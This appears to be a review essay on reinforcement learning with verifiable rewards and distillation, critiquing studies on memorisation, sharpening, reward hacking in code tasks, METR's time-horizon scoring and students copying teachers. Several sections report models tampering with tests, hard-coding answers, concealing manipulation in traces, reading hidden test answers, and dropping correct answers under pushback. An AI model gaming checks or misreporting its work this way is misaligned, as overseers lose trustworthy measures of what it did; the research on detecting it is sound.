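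Their first piece of evidence is perplexity, which is $e^L$ for an average loss per token of $L$ and is lower when the model predicts the text better. During training with wrong-answer rewards, the perplexity of the right answers to MATH-500 fell while that of the full text rose. Yan and colleagues call this the perplexity paradox and interpret it as a sign that the model was linking prompts directly to stored answers. In Llama and OLMo models, both perplexities rose. This contrast is consistent with recall, but it does not show what caused the higher scores.

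The model processes text through a stack of 28 layers. Yan and colleagues claim that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall and that the layers from 21 onwards adapt to the result. To test this causally, they reset some of the weights in these layers to their values before training. The table shows accuracy on the questions whose answers had gone from wrong to right.

| Version of the model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
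|---|---|---|
| Trained with spurious rewards | 98% | 88% |
| Same, with layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
| Same, with layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Untrained | 78% | 50% |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 but barely affected accuracy on the questions that the model had answered correctly all along. This is fairly good evidence that changes in these layers contribute to the gain.

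This is much weaker evidence that the layers recall memorised answers. The untrained model scored 78% on MATH-500 questions that Yan and colleagues had selected because it got them wrong. It could evidently answer most of them under slightly different conditions, so the selection may partly reflect chance or prompting. Yan and colleagues count MinervaMath as contaminated, but Qwen could complete almost none of its problems in the test by Wu and colleagues. Yet the reset had a larger effect on MinervaMath than on MATH-500. Keeping the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22 gave 46% on MinervaMath, slightly less than the untrained model, so these layers alone do not produce the gain.

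Yan and colleagues also strengthened or weakened a few neurons in single layers. In layer 18, this raised accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 4.4 points or lowered it by 3.8. But they chose the neurons partly for promoting the tokens of the right answer, so strengthening them could raise accuracy whether the model recalled the answer or worked it out. A sweep over all the layers also produced changes of this size in many other places.

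In a more selective version, the program weakens the neurons only when a classifier decides that a question looks leaked. It acted on 79 of 128 questions that had gone from wrong to right on MATH-500, and the model lost 19 of its right answers. The program never intervened on questions from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so accuracy on them did not change. This shows that the classifier is selective, but not whether weakening the same neurons would harm ordinary reasoning.

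The proposed mechanism may also be specific to Qwen2.5-Math. Qwen3-8B showed signs of contamination and a similar pattern of weight changes, though in a later layer. But copying internal activity from the trained Qwen3-8B into the untrained version did not produce the middle-layer recovery seen in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### Right counts and wrong lists

When a model gives only a short final answer, it is hard to tell whether it solved the problem or guessed. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, used two kinds of generated puzzle in which the answer is a count, but the model must also list the items counted. In activity scheduling, the model receives up to 16 activities with start and end times and chooses as many as possible without overlaps. In the longest increasing subsequence task, it receives a row of numbers and picks as many as possible, in order, so that each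 is larger than the one before. For the row 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the best list is the third, fourth and fifth numbers, so the answer is 3.

A model can easily guess the right count but can rarely guess the right list. Alam and Rastogi kept only puzzles with exactly one best list, so a program can check the model's list against a single correct answer.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with a reward for the count alone, then sampled 256 times on each test puzzle. In the scheduling task, its most common count was right for 68% of the puzzles, up from 24%, and its most common list was right for 34%, up from 0.4%. Training on counts had apparently taught it something about finding schedules. In the subsequence task, the counts improved but the lists did not, and the model stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates. A small bonus for including a trace made it write traces again,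 but these nearly always contained Python code that the model did not work through, and the lists still did not improve.

Alam and Rastogi think the subsequence model learned rules of thumb for estimating the count. They tried to predict its counts from features of the row, such as how often the numbers rise. The features explained none of the variation in the untrained model's counts and 74% of the variation after training. However, some of the features are simple approximations of the right count, so they would also predict the counts of a model that solved the puzzles properly. The features explained even more of the variation, 78% and 84%, in the counts of models rewarded for their lists, though these models found far more of the right lists. The gap between the accuracy of counts and lists is better evidence of a shortcut. But rewarding only the count does little to encourage a careful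 list, so the gap may overstate how often the model guesses.

Rewarding an exact list raised the share of puzzles with a correct majority list to 72% in scheduling and 42% in the subsequence task. The standard way to schedule activities is to sort them by end time and then take each one that fits. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded only the sorting step, the model gave the whole sorted list as its final answer, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. After 30 such updates, switching to the reward for the count no longer helped, even on the training puzzles.

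### Whether RLVR adds reasoning or sharpens it

The scheduling results also bear on a wider dispute. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that RLVR only makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find, an effect often called sharpening. Their evidence was pass@K, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in K attempts. Models trained with RLVR did better with one attempt, but models without RLVR overtook them given enough attempts.

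In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply that pass@K gives too much credit for lucky guesses. If a model guesses the right answer in 1% of attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 256 attempts is $1-0.99^{256}$, or 92%. They therefore count an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning trace are correct. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did better after RLVR than before it at every K up to 1,024.

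An 8-billion-parameter language model judged the traces, and it may prefer the tidier writing of a trained model, although Wen and colleagues checked its reliability by hand. The scheduling puzzles avoid this problem because a program checks the lists. Within 256 attempts, the untrained model got the count right on nearly every puzzle, slightly more often than the trained one. It got the exact list right on 14% of puzzles, compared with 64% for the trained model. For this task at least, RLVR led the model to solutions that the untrained model did not find in 256 attempts, though the untrained model might have found them with many more.

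Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that GRPO favours correct reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the share of traces that are correct, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the chances that a correct and a flawed trace lead to a right answer, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average advantage of a correct trace is

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

which is positive whenever $\alpha > \beta$. They conclude that the share of correct traces keeps rising.

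That conclusion does not always follow, because $\beta$ can change during training and updates to one kind of output affect the others. The digit experiment by Moya and colleagues is a counterexample in which correct answers play the role of correct traces. The condition held at the start, but $\beta$ rose towards 1 as copied hints became dominant, and the correct answers almost disappeared.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, support the sharpening view with measurements of a model's internal activity. They followed the billion-parameter model OLMo-2-1B through 13 training checkpoints on school arithmetic. They planted mistakes in correct solutions and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the mistakes from the model's activity. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random faulty case above a random clean one, so guessing scores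 0.5. For one type of mistake, the scores stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, and two other types also showed no clear trend. Other probes distinguished early checkpoints from late ones with a score of 0.93 from activity at the final answer, but could barely do so from activity at the reasoning steps.

The study is small, and there was little improvement to explain, since accuracy on the first attempt rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%. The first checkpoint came after 200 training steps, so the probes would have missed any earlier change. In a follow-up that covered every layer, the best probes already scored about 0.98, which left almost no room for improvement. Bangera and Gupta also found that pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, and they take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge. The high starting value does suggest that the model could already solve most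 of the problems. The rise is about three of the 128 problems in that test, and if it is real, it counts slightly against pure sharpening.

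## Code that passes its tests without solving the task

Many different programs can do the same job, so a verifier for code relies on tests, which run the program on a few inputs and check the results. A program can pass these tests without doing what the user asked. If the model can edit the test files, as coding agents often can, it may be able to pass without writing a working program.

### Arithmetic puzzles with editable tests

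In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a model can edit the tests but a program can still compute the true reward exactly. In each puzzle, the model must reach a target by combining given numbers with ordinary arithmetic, using each number once. For example, it can reach 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10 with 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10.

The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and it returns both. The training reward depends on whether the returned test accepts the returned solution. The true reward, which isn't used in training, is 1 only if the solution solves the original puzzle. A model cheats when it earns the training reward without the true one. It can do this only by changing the test or the puzzle, so the cheating is tampering rather than a shortcut.

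Khalifa and colleagues trained eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on these puzzles, using GRPO. Six got better at solving the puzzles. The other two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. Qwen2.5-3B ended up cheating on about 60% of puzzles, always by changing the target to a number it could reach. On the puzzle above, it tried a few sums and then replaced 57 with 175.

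### A habit inherited from the teacher

The experimenters then added a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The teacher was OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution. They kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the returned test, a common way to filter a teacher's outputs. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were cheats, which the filter could not remove because a cheat by definition passes the test.

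Most of the models that had resisted cheating now cheated some of the time. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during training, and Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of puzzles in the final evaluation. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated.

Immediately after fine-tuning, every model's cheating rate was close to zero, so a developer testing the students then would have seen little wrong. But reinforcement learning needs only a few examples. Each training step had 256 rollouts, so a student that cheated as often as its teacher would produce about three cheats per step. If one of the eight rollouts for a puzzle is a cheat and the other seven fail, the cheat gets an advantage of +2.65.

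The best evidence that the students inherited the habit is that removing the teacher's cheats before fine-tuning kept Qwen2.5-7B's cheating near zero during the same reinforcement learning. Its true reward rose to about 0.78, the highest of any version. The form of the cheating also suggests inheritance. After learning from o4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, which was one of the teacher's methods, whereas Qwen2.5-3B had only ever changed the puzzle.

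To test how the share of cheats in the fine-tuning data affects later cheating, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Models fine-tuned on more cheats generally started cheating earlier during reinforcement learning. Llama 3.2 3B ended with a cheating rate of around 80% with all three sets. With the 5% set, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%, compared with 45% to 52% for both models with the other two sets.

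They conclude that the share of cheats matters, rather than their number. This experiment cannot separate the two because the set's size was fixed, so the number rose with the share. Comparing it with the earlier run is more informative. Llama 3.2 3B stayed below 20% after seeing roughly 190 cheats among 15,599 solutions, but reached 80% after seeing at least 100 among 2,000. The number alone does not determine the outcome, although the larger set also gave the model far more practice at solving puzzles honestly.

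That practice may matter a lot. With 5% cheats in its fine-tuning data, Qwen2.5-3B cheated much less than it had with no fine-tuning. So 1.2% cheats was enough for some models, but it is not a general threshold.

### From puzzles to ordinary programming

Khalifa and colleagues also tested three of the trained models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and on harder problems from the practice site LeetCode. The models saw up to three of each problem's tests. Another language model, GPT-5 nano, judged whether each solution that passed those visible tests had cheated, for instance by storing the expected answers. The table shows the share of passing solutions that it flagged.

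| Model | HumanEval, before reinforcement learning | HumanEval, after | LeetCode, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% (original model) | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% (original model) | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3% (after fine-tuning) | 17% | 10% |

In one problem, the trained Qwen2.5-7B had to write a function that finds a number's largest divisor other than the number itself. Both visible tests used prime numbers, for which the answer is 1, and the model's function returned 1 for every input. This is a shortcut because the function exploits gaps in the tests without tampering with them. Khalifa and colleagues infer that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit the reward, beyond the specific trick they practised on the puzzles.

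The percentages cover only solutions that pass the visible tests, so part of the increase may not come from more cheating. If training on puzzles made a model worse at ordinary programming, fewer genuine solutions would pass, and cheating solutions would make up a larger share even if their number stayed the same. The judge also agrees with human annotators on only 75% to 97% of cases.

But rewarding the cheats contributed. As the experimenters increased the penalty for cheating on the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode.

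The penalty reduced the reward for a cheat from 1 to $1-p$, with $p$ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, so a cheat still earned more than a failed attempt. When a GRPO group contains only cheats and failures, the penalty has almost no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. It helps only when at least one rollout in the group solves the puzzle. It still cut cheating on the puzzles to below 20%, and the true reward continued to rise. The penalty needs no answer key, since comparing the returned files with the originals reveals the tampering.

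Telling the model not to cheat worked less well. It suppressed cheating quickly, but a strict instruction drove the true reward to zero and a milder one left it near 40%. Another method, inoculation prompting, describes the loophole in the training prompt and removes that text afterwards. The models cheated almost all the time when the text was present but almost never once it was removed. However, the true reward fell early in training and only partly recovered.

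### Wrong patches that pass real tests

Real software has no formula for the true reward, so *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) uses the project's own fix as a stand-in. The main audit covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model receives an issue (a report of a real problem in an open-source Python project) and writes a patch (a change to the code). The project's own fix is called the reference patch.

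Rajan had a language model write up to three patches intended to pass the tests without fixing the issue. The model saw the issue, the relevant tests and the start of the reference patch. A program then checked whether each patch that passed had essentially the same text as the reference. If it did not, another model wrote a script that ran both versions on 6 to 12 inputs. Like the selection-error audit of access-decision verifiers, this tests the verifier before anyone trains on it.

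| Attacker | Tasks that accept a patch with different behaviour | Tasks where the difference shows on an input the issue states |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the reference (average of three runs) | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The 22.4% rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. A model in training would not normally see the reference, so the last row is closer to its situation. The sampled tasks also come from only two of the benchmark's twelve projects.

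Comparing patches with the reference corrected the audit's first version, from June 2026, which had reported a rate of 28.6%, or 14 tasks. On three of those tasks, the supposed exploits were the reference fix. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the reference, 31% of its passing patches were copies of it, perhaps because fixing the problem was the simplest way to pass the tests, or because the model had memorised the fix.

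A patch can also behave differently and still be legitimate. Rajan read Sonnet 4's patches and judged that only 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%) had a clear exploit.

Weak tests could inflate benchmark scores, but it is hard to tell by how much. Sonnet 5.5 exploited 28 tasks in its first run, and models in 134 published submissions passed those tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap probably reflects which tasks are easy to pass, because Sonnet 5.5 passed the tests on only 32 tasks in that run, including the 28 it exploited. When Rajan compared exploited tasks with randomly chosen passable ones, the first run's result was compatible with chance, and pooling all three runs gave only modest evidence of an effect.

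### Wrong fixes in training data

Deliberate attacks show what the tests permit, which may be very different from what models usually do. Rajan therefore examined attempts that developers had already used to train a model. SWE-smith, a project that generates programming tasks, released 5,016 attempts by coding agents, and its developers had fine-tuned SWE-agent-LM-32B on them. They had kept each attempt because its patch passed the tests. Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the reference solutions.

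| Result for the 873 rewarded patches | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves differently on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Behaves differently on an input the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged to be a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |

The 19.4% figure is higher than the 6.9% figure because running two programs can show that their results differ but not which one is right. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 patches and judged 91 of the differences harmless, such as those in item order, formatting or random numbers. In 15 of these, the rewarded patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did. It found another 18 unclear.

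The 6.9% figure is less certain than the 19.4% because it depends on these judgements. A different Claude model that did not see the first verdicts confirmed 56 of the 60 wrong fixes and marked another 32 patches as wrong. The share is 6.4% if we count only the patches both models marked as wrong, and 10.5% if we count those marked by either model. No person checked the verdicts. Rajan also left out patches whose text matched the reference, so the share among all rewarded patches is probably slightly lower.

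Some of the wrong fixes look like cheating. One recognised the random numbers used in the tests and returned prepared answers. Others were incomplete repairs or removed security checks. In two other training sets, 5.4% and 2.3% of the fixes were wrong.

These shares are higher than the 1.2% of o4-mini's solutions that were cheats, but an incomplete repair teaches a model something different from rewriting the test, and may do much less harm. Rajan does not claim that the wrong fixes damaged the models trained on them. He cites a preregistered experiment on short Python problems in which faulty tests changed scores on held-out problems by only 0.20 points.

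### Why a repaired test must accept the reference

A developer who finds a wrong patch that passes the existing tests can add a test to reject it. Rajan had a language model write such tests and ran them on the reference patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference patch. Typical causes were a wrong import or a misunderstanding of what the function should do.

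A test that rejects every patch would look successful if it were checked only against the wrong patch. In training, correct solutions would then earn no reward. The models trained on decimal sums often got around this problem by rewording their answers, but rewording would not help against a test that rejects everything.

Asking a language model whether the repair worked was not reliable either. Across four versions of the procedure, a judging model declared 92 times that a new test blocked a wrong patch. Running the tests settled 61 of these cases:

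| New test on the reference | New test on the wrong patch | Effect | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Closes this gap | 31 |
| Passes | Passes | Leaves the gap open | 16 |
| Fails | Either result | Rejects a correct fix | 14 |

In the version that did not first run the tests on the reference, the judge marked 7 of 8 tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan later required every repair to pass on the reference and fail on the wrong patch. The procedure produced a suitable test for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes eventually obtained from SWE-smith's data.

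Tests should at least accept the reference solution, but tests that do can still reject other correct solutions. An OpenAI audit cited by Rajan found that tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks. Tests that reject one wrong patch can also still accept others. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring tasks for SWE-bench Pro V2, and Rajan's attacker still found exploits in 23 of 100 tasks.

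Ordinary attempts to solve tasks seem to contain far fewer wrong patches than such attacks suggest. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, the attacker exploited 9 of 112 tasks (8%), but Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong fixes among 1,344 passing patches from leading models (0.9%). Rajan treats the 0.9% as a lower bound. Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. Neither figure is a settled error rate, because the two audits used different models and different rules for what counts as wrong.

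### Strict and default checkers

A developer can measure the reward gap during training by scoring the same programs with two checkers. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used a default checker whose test run the submitted code could manipulate, and a strict checker that ran the solution separately and compared its outputs directly. If $\rho_L$ and $\rho_S$ are the pass rates under the default and strict checkers, the gap is

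$$\rho_L - \rho_S.$$

The gap between the two pass rates equals the share of programs that pass only the default checker minus the share that pass only the strict one. Suppose 70 of 100 programs pass the default checker, 50 pass the strict one, and 48 pass both. Then 22 programs pass only the default checker and 2 pass only the strict one, so the gap is 20 points. Because the gap can understate how often the checkers disagree, it is better to compare the results program by program.

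Hu and colleagues trained four open models on difficult programming problems for 500 steps and rewarded them only for passing the default checker. The models had already been trained on synthetic documents about how the testing software worked. When the prompts did not mention cheating, the pass rate on the default checker rose above the pass rate on a stricter one in all four models. When the prompts described the ways to manipulate the tests, the default pass rate rose while the strict rate stayed near zero. Forbidding manipulation in the prompt delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it.

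A program that passes the default checker but fails a strict one has not necessarily cheated, because the strict checker can reject programs for reasons unrelated to cheating. Hu and colleagues therefore count a case as cheating only if they also find a known form of manipulation in the code. Such cases accounted for most of the gap between the two checkers.

The strict checker uses the same test inputs as the default one, so a program that stores the expected answers passes both. Hu and colleagues report that most of the Qwen models' strict passes came from such programs. The gap between the two checkers here mainly measures tampering. Detecting stored answers would require new inputs.

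Reading the traces would have been a poor substitute for cutting them short to see whether the answer still passes, a test that does not depend on the manipulation being disclosed. Among confirmed cheats, the manipulation was concealed or presented as legitimate in about 30% of traces for the two Qwen models and in nearly all traces for the Gemma and Llama models.

### Three time horizons for one model

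How evaluators score cheating can greatly change how capable a leading model appears. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In some cases it obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

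| Scoring of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not stated |

The range is so wide partly because few tasks are long. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's collection take a person 16 hours or more. A few results can therefore change the estimate a lot, and excluding the attempts with cheating removed all the data for several of the informative long tasks.

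Leaving out attempts in which a model cheated can also make it look more capable than it is. If it cheats mainly when it cannot solve a task, as o4-mini did on the arithmetic puzzles, most of those attempts would otherwise have been failures. Scoring them as failures can make the model look less capable, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Under all three rules, any cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as success.

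The standard rule is the most sensible of the three for estimating how often the model completes a task as instructed, but it does not measure what the model could do if it stopped cheating. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on the general trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the published summary, but METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions.

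## Students that copy a teacher's length and wording

The puzzle models learned to cheat from o4-mini. A student can also copy its teacher's writing style, which can make it look more capable than it is. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's outputs, then a popular and cheap way to improve a weaker model. According to the conference version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, the students had up to 13 billion parameters and trained on up to 150 million tokens. Crowd workers rated their answers as competitive with ChatGPT's, but on automatic tests the students closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT unless the training data contained many examples of the task. They copied ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy, and human raters could easily miss the difference.

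Reasoning distillation gives a student more to learn from, because the student also trains on the teacher's long reasoning traces. Developers usually test these students on problems with checkable answers, where a confident tone doesn't raise the score, and many students do well. But *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that students can also copy long and unnecessary reasoning. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes distilled models that repeat themselves or keep reconsidering and never give a final answer.

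### Trace length and human response times

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested whether students still write more when a problem is harder. The title begins with a Chinese idiom about someone who tries to copy how the people of Handan walk, fails, and forgets his own walk. The study builds on de Varda and colleagues (2025), who found that the length of a reasoning model's trace predicts how long people take to solve the same problem.

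The experimenters compared 14 models: DeepSeek-R1, the chat model DeepSeek-V3, six students of R1 with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and six chat models from the same families as the students. The models worked through 448 problems in six tasks, which ranged from arithmetic and syllogisms to everyday judgements about causes. Between 24 and 310 people had solved each kind of problem.

For R1 and its students, the cost $C$ of a problem is the number of tokens in the trace. The chat models do not write a separate trace, so the experimenters asked them to think step by step and counted the whole answer. They then calculated the correlation

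$$r = \text{Corr}(\log C,\ \log \text{human response time}),$$

which is 1 if the two rise together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

| Models | Average correlation with human response times | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.558 | 95.9% |
| Six chat models | 0.534 | 85.7% |
| Six students of R1 | 0.341 | 90.0% |

Hu, Peng and colleagues conclude that the students copied the length of R1's reasoning without learning when to use it. They treat chat-tuned models as the students before distillation, but DeepSeek made most of the students from raw base models. The drop from 0.534 to 0.341 could therefore partly reflect the missing chat tuning.

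Two further measures compare the students with R1 directly. For the first, the experimenters divided the length of each trace by R1's average for that task. The students' ratios averaged about 1 and had a similar spread to R1's. The second, which they call a difficulty fingerprint, records whether a model wrote more or less on each problem than it usually did in that task. The students' fingerprints had a correlation of only 0.32 with R1's. So the students wrote about as much as R1 overall, but their longer traces were often on different problems. This is better evidence of surface copying than the human response times, because R1 is what the students were supposed to imitate. However, the chat models' fingerprints were only slightly closer to R1's, at 0.39, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

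### What the 2.44 multiplier means

The last measure is the number of tokens a model spends per correct answer:

$$I_E = \frac{\text{average cost}}{\text{accuracy}}.$$

A model that averages 500 tokens and gets 80% of the problems right has an $I_E$ of 625. When Hu, Peng and colleagues fitted a straight line through the origin, the students' $I_E$ was about 2.44 times that of the matching chat models. They call this the Linear Inflation Law and say that students lengthen their earlier output by a fixed factor, however complex the problem is.

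This can't be literally true of individual problems. If a student wrote exactly 2.44 times as much on every problem, then

$$\log(2.44\,C) = \log 2.44 + \log C,$$

and adding a constant does not change a correlation. The students would have kept the chat models' 0.534. Their lower correlation means that the stretching varied from problem to problem in a way that did not follow human response times. The regression uses averages, which hide this variation, so 2.44 is only a typical increase in cost.

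The extra tokens may also have improved accuracy, since all six students had a higher average accuracy than their chat counterparts. The gains were largest on syllogisms, where average accuracy rose from 83.9% to 96.4%, and relational reasoning, where it rose from 78.7% to 87.2%. The chat models already scored about 98% on arithmetic, so the extra tokens there were mostly wasted.

Hu, Peng and colleagues also conclude that human-like effort comes from reinforcement learning and is lost in imitation. Their comparison cannot establish this, because R1 is far larger than its students and the study includes no small model trained with reinforcement learning as R1 was. DeepSeek-V3 and the chat models also came fairly close to R1's correlation without that kind of training. The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning gives filler and crucial steps the same weight, but GRPO does too, so equal weighting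 alone cannot explain the difference. Reinforcement learning does differ in rewarding only the traces that end in an accepted answer.

### Whether response time is a test of reasoning

Problems that are hard for people aren't necessarily hard for a good solver. People slow down when they have to carry a digit, remember several facts at once or read a long sentence, but a pocket calculator takes about as long for 20 + 30 as for 47 + 86 and gets both right. A model may also write more on wordier problems simply because it restates them, so problem length could explain part of the correlation.

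Vankov and colleagues argued in 2026 that the original correlation does not support claims about human-like reasoning. De Varda and colleagues replied that trace length also correlates with accuracy and known sources of difficulty. Hu, Peng and colleagues suggest that both sides are partly right, because the correlation holds for R1 but is weaker in its students.

The measure has a more basic problem as a test of internalised reasoning, because it doesn't check whether a student still answers correctly when the problem is changed. A student could match human response times closely and fail every new problem, or solve them all without matching those times. The low correlation is better evidence that the students use tokens inefficiently than that they can't reason.

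### Large gains from 920 traces

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, argue that students learn a flexible way of reasoning as well as its vocabulary. They collected all 920 problems from the 1983 to 2023 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and had R1 write one solution to each. They kept every solution, including the roughly 15% with wrong answers. They then fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on this set and compared it with three published models that other groups had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning alone (zero-RL).

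| Benchmark | Base model | Best zero-RL model | Distilled model | Average length, base | Average length, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.8% | 50.6% | 61.2% | 1,148 | 13,975 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 1,088 | 15,034 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 1.9% | 20.9% | 34.6% | 969 | 16,609 |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.9% | 57.7% | 60.0% | 565 | 10,237 |
| MATH-500 | 70.1% | 90.7% | 93.8% | 603 | 4,239 |

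Imitating R1's tone alone could hardly produce such gains, because GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions and the training problems were all mathematics. The base model probably had much of the necessary knowledge already, since 920 examples cannot teach much new material. But the training did more than help it choose among answers it could already produce easily. The base model solved 27.9% of AIME 2025 problems at least once in eight attempts, while the distilled model averaged 50.0% with a single attempt.

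The distilled model wrote about 7 times as much as the base model on MATH-500, the easiest of these benchmarks, and 17 times as much on HMMT, another mathematics competition. This difference is also evidence against a fixed multiplier on length. But these figures are averages over whole benchmarks, so the model could still have allocated its tokens poorly within each one, as Hu, Peng and colleagues found on their simpler tasks.

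The distilled model's wording closely resembled R1's. It often used "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", which the zero-RL models almost never used. To test whether these words mattered, Hu, Lu and colleagues prevented the model from producing the most distinctive ones. Its score fell from 61.2% to 50.3% on AIME 2024 but only from 93.8% to 91.7% on MATH-500. In one example, the model got around the ban by switching to Chinese whenever it questioned a step or tried another approach.

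They take this as a sign that the model had learned the behaviour behind the words. The switch to Chinese does suggest that it had learned more than particular English tokens. The drop in scores is harder to interpret, because the banned list included ordinary words such as "but" and "me", and losing those could damage any writing. A useful control would be to ban equally common words that have nothing to do with reconsidering.

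They also had GPT-4o count how often each model changed its approach or reflected on its progress. Models that did so more often scored higher. But the distilled model also wrote much longer responses on most of the benchmarks, and longer responses have more room for these behaviors, so the correlation does not show that the behaviors caused the higher scores.

### A chemistry student that stopped backtracking

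A student can also unlearn a habit when its teacher's traces lack it. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained models to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. The models read the starting molecules in a text notation and write the product in the same notation. A program accepts the prediction only if the predicted molecule exactly matches the recorded one.

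The teacher, Kimi K3, wrote a trace for each of 40,000 reactions. The experimenters fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these traces and the recorded products. They then trained it on its own correct solutions, a method called rejection sampling. Finally, they used DPO on pairs of its own correct and incorrect solutions. At each stage they counted phrases that usually signal backtracking, such as "wait" and "let me reconsider".

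| Source of the traces | Backtracking phrases per 1,000 tokens | Traces with at least one | Accuracy on 5,000 test reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 11.9 | 100% | 1.2% |
| Kimi K3's training traces | 0.23 | 10.6% | |
| Student after fine-tuning on them | 0.27 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| After rejection sampling | 0.32 | 13.6% | 38.9% |
| After DPO | 0.33 | 14.6% | 42.8% |

The student's rate of backtracking fell to almost exactly the rate in its training data. Kimi K3 may backtrack more when it has to solve a problem. Here, the experimenters had shown it the product and asked for a concise trace under fixed headings, so it had little reason to try alternatives. Their count is also based only on wording, so a phrase like "instead of" counts as backtracking even in an ordinary description. No one has yet compared the counts with human judgements.

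Qwen2.5-32B had picked up "wait" from R1 and this student lost it, but both became far more accurate. The number of such words therefore reflects the training traces more than how well a model reasons.

After the first stage, telling the chemistry student to consider alternatives brought back some of the wording, raising the backtracking rate from 0.27 to 0.66, but left accuracy practically unchanged. Telling it to think more made the traces a third longer and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points.

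### Giving up correct answers

Aneesh and colleagues also tested how the student responded to feedback. They returned its answer with a comment that did not depend on whether the answer was right. The student could see its earlier answer but not the trace. The table gives the results after the last training stage, with an attempt from scratch for comparison.

| What happened after the first answer | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
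|---|---|---|
| Neutral request to review it | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Student told that it was right | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| Student told that it was wrong | 32.3% | 6.4% |
| New attempt without feedback | 25.1% | 17.4% |

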